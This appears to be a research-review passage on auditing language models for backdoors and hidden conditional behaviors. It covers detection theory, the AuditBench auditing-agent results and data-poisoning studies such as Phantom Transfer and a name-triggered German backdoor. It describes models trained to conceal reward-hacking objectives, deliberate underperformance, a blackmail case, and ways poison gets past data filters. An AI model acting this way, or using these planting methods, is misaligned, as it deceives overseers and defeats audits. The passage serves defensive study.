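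The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a trace appears in 60% of models with an implanted conditional behavior and in 20% of models with an intended one, so the ratio is 3. If one in 50 such behaviors is implanted, the odds before the measurement are 1 to 49. Finding the trace raises them to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. A ratio of 100 would raise the probability to about 67%.

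To estimate the ratio, researchers would need two collections of models with known histories. One would contain behaviors that real attackers implanted, and the other hidden switches that developers trained on purpose. Both would have to reflect the triggers, dataset sizes and training methods that people use in practice. The published experiments don't include such a pair. Researchers built nearly all the backdoors themselves, often with far more poisoned data than an attacker needs, so these models reflect researchers' habits. The matched controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues can't serve as the second collection, because they have no hidden behavior.

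The collections would also have to be fairly large. If the trace appears in a share $p$ of $n$ implanted models and a share $q$ of $n$ intended ones, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{p}{q}\,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}+\frac{1-q}{nq}}\right)$$

With the shares above and 20 models of each kind, the interval runs from 1.2 to 7.7, so the trace could be anywhere from nearly uninformative to quite informative. With 200 models of each kind, the interval narrows to between 2.2 and 4.0.

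Even a precise estimate could become outdated once attackers learned of it. If a share $r$ of them imitated developers well enough to leave the trace as often as developers do, a ratio of $R$ would fall to $r + (1-r)R$. A ratio of 3 would fall to 2 if half of them did this, and to 1 if all of them did, in which case the measurement would carry no information.

An auditor can strengthen weak evidence by multiplying the likelihood ratios from several measurements, but only if the measurements are independent within each category of model, implanted or intended. A small, repetitive dataset can produce a single strong direction, a clear trace in the weights and leaked training examples together, so these three findings may provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also needs a third category for accidental behaviors, because ordinary training can leave hidden behaviors that nobody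 wanted.

### When detection is possible in principle

Whether a model has a hidden conditional behavior does depend only on the weights, but extracting the answer may be very hard. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the difficulty through a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks an original function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
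2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and must decide which.

The defender can read the whole function and already has the suspicious input, like a monitor that checks prompts as they arrive. An auditor without a suspicious input has a harder task. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that nobody can find efficiently.

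Defense is possible in the game because the attacker can't choose the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make it the special input of $f$, then pick a different special input for $f^*$ at random. In both cases the defender would see a function with one special input, together with another input that is almost certainly ordinary, and could only guess which function it was.

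In this example, only the history of the two functions, specifically which one came first, makes one of them the backdoored version. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has committed to $f$ removes this symmetry.

If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The *VC dimension*, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win reliably when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, since the attacker must then choose a function that is odd for its class.

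The defender's winning strategy is to predict what a more typical function would output on the suspicious input. The defender bases this prediction on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ ordinary inputs and the suspect function's outputs on them. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, that is 200,000 inputs, and the chance that the backdoor changed any of their outputs is at most about 20%. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the defender concludes that the suspicious input is a trigger.

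This method can take exponential time. With realistic limits on computation, Christiano and colleagues show that defense is feasible for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For general logical circuits of moderate size, defense is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit. Ordinary training is unlikely to scramble a network this way, but a trained network may still be hard to read for reasons nobody intended.

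For one class, the defender can look directly at how the function reached its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and the trigger reaches a leaf $a$ questions deep in the original tree and $b$ questions deep in the backdoored one. The two paths together fix at most $a+b$ bits, and the trees disagree on every input that shares those bits. Therefore

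$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a+b \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, at least one of the two leaves is 20 or more questions deep. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$ of the time, or about 0.1%. A very deep leaf is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, and the defender can check the leaf's depth by evaluating the tree once.

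A backdoor in a decision tree creates a deep leaf, which is reached on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Interpretability researchers hope to find a similar mechanism in language models. But a developer who adds a rare exception to a tree also creates a deep leaf, so leaf depth is evidence of a rare exception but doesn't show that an attacker added it. An attacker can also hide a backdoor without leaving this kind of signal. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor in which, on random inputs, each gate receives every pattern of incoming values at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger.

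### Which tools help an auditor

In an auditing game, researchers hide a behavior in a real language model, and a team that doesn't know what the behavior is tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden reward-hacking objective and had been trained further to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with access only to the models' outputs could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

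Human auditing teams are hard to assemble, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They implanted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 documents describing a fictional model with that behavior. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total.

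The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied inputs | no | 58.0% |
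| Having the model write the user's messages, with the helper | no | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the helper | no | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's outputs. One had the model write the user's side of the conversation. This resembles the first step of Microsoft's scanner and works for a similar reason, since the model reproduces the kind of user it saw in training. The model that praised Anthropic researchers wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behavior in 29 of 32 attempts when the model had received the weaker form of training against confession. None of the tools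 that read or changed the model's internals helped with this behavior, which is one of the closest in the set to a backdoor.

Those tools did help on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, which also penalized examples of confessions, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On models that combined the stronger training with example conversations, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. How well a tool works therefore depends on the model's training, which the auditor of an unknown model doesn't know.

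Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features in that model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering misled the agent by making models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

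A stronger auditor might do better. Reading neurons did help Claude Opus 5.5 in the audits of 68 LoRA adapters, but that auditor could also see what fine-tuning had changed. None of the *AuditBench* tools compared the model with its base. The two results are compatible if reading internals helps most when the auditor can compare the model with an earlier version.

All 56 models in *AuditBench* had an implanted behavior, and the agent's instructions were to find it, so the benchmark does not test whether an auditor can recognize intent. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that Llama had quirks before they changed it, so an agent could report a real problem that they hadn't planted and still fail. In an audit of an unknown model, nobody has a list of which behaviors were implanted. Several of the implanted behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, are ones a company might train into a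 product.

### What the training data adds

Training data can reveal much that is hard to extract from the weights. Even in the hardest case that Christiano and colleagues study, a defender who had the secret key that the attacker used to build the function could easily recognize the trigger. They suggest that access to the training process and its data might similarly make detection feasible in real models.

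Reading the data may not be enough, however. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed a model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary requests concisely. They discarded every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable fondness for it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favor the subject. None of 11 defenses applied to the data reliably stopped this, including a filter whose instructions described the attack in full and a method that paraphrased every answer.

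In *GhostBusters*, Rosser and colleagues tested whether an auditor could work out what was hidden in these datasets. They report that GradDiff identifies the hidden trait without needing labeled examples of it. This means an auditor can detect a planted preference from a dataset even when no individual answer reveals it. But knowing that a dataset makes a model favor the United Kingdom doesn't establish that anyone intended this. The model that wrote the answers might already have had the preference, without any secret instruction.

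Unwanted traits do pass from one model to another by accident. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that was often confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove these traits, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did. A record of which model wrote each answer can therefore be more useful to an auditor than the answers themselves.

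Checking each part of the training data separately can also mislead an auditor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists that the normal model had written for other users. The model trained on this mixture had a backdoor. It answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

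Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Nor did the backdoor appear when the researchers removed the names or replaced the clean lists with general instructions. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists supply a contrast. In the poisoned data, Michael and number lists always occur together, so the model can attribute the German influence to the task. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for it, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

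$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

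$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to about 0.76. The formula doesn't explain everything, because another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor with no clean data when it was trained on enough poisoned lists.

The effect also occurs with harmful behavior, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on examples of reward hacking, each with an inoculation prompt that asked for it. After training, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before. When reward hacking made up only 20% of the data and the rest was the model's own normal answers, the rate was 15.7%. The language-model experiments cover two small models, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining.

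Clean data can change how a poison works. It made almost no difference to Souly and colleagues' backdoors. In *Phantom Transfer* it diluted the poison, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In the German experiment, the clean data made the backdoor work. An auditor who receives separate datasets from several suppliers needs to know how the developer combined them, and may have to train a model on the whole mixture to learn the mixture's effect.

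This also makes it harder to say who implanted a behavior. An attacker could supply lists that pass every test, and the developer's own data would then turn them into a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues point out that a backdoor could also form without an attacker. A company that distills several specialized models into one might include a model with an unwanted trait, and the new model could learn to show that trait only in that specialist's field.

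### An order of work for a model of unknown origin

When a firm downloads a coding assistant with no stated base model, the auditor's first task is to find any hidden conditional behavior, before asking who wanted it. *AuditBench* suggests starting with large numbers of varied prompts and with text that the model writes in the user's role. If the auditor can identify a related public model, comparing the two may reveal more. If this search shows that the assistant adds an obscure software package to payroll programs, the auditor has a suspicion worth checking. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because the trigger could be a string that the auditor never tried. An automated flag alone would not justify an accusation, since most flags are false when backdoors are rare.

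Next, to confirm that the condition causes the behavior, the auditor gives the assistant many pairs of requests that differ only in whether the program handles payroll or, say, inventory, and counts how often the package appears. The auditor can then ablate the components or direction that seem responsible, and check that the package disappears while the code still works. If so, the behavior is real, and the auditor has identified some of what the model uses to produce it. If the ablation fails, the behavior may still be real, since Harabor and colleagues could not reliably suppress backdoors by steering even when they knew the backdoors were there. An authorized switch would pass the same tests, so the auditor still can't say whether the behavior was implanted.

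The content of the behavior is often better evidence of intent than anything in the activations. If the model recommends a package that sends salary data to an unknown server, few legitimate developers would have wanted that, so it could be very strong evidence that the behavior was implanted. If the package is a mediocre product sold by the company that fine-tuned the model, promotion is a more likely explanation. The auditor should also ask who benefits, but an attacker can make someone else look responsible, and an accident may benefit nobody. The harm from DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, for example, is easier to describe than its cause. A package that steals salary data is reason enough for the firm to stop using the model, even before it knows the cause.

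To learn more about intent, the auditor can compare the behavior with what the developer has published about the training. A genuine manual that tells users about the package is good evidence that the behavior was intended. If the developer published nothing about it, the behavior may still have been intended, because developers leave many deliberate choices undocumented. If the training data is available, the auditor can search it for the package and retrain a model with the suspicious examples removed or replaced. The rest of the data should stay the same, because its clean examples may help make the backdoor work. Retraining can show which data produced the behavior, but not why the data was included.

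Answering that last question requires provenance records that show who supplied each dataset, which model wrote it, who approved it, and what changed between versions. If the payroll examples came from an outside contributor and nobody at the developer had asked for them, the auditor has direct evidence about consent. Reproducing the same weights from the records would show that the records account for the model. Even then, the model could contain a backdoor, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that an attacker can follow the prescribed training procedure and still plant one by manipulating its random choices. Records can also be forged, and an employee who approved the examples may have been working for someone else. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend combining provenance with audits of both the data and the finished model. If the uploader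 kept no records, the auditor can still report what the assistant does with payroll programs and what the package does with the data, but may be unable to determine who wanted the behavior.
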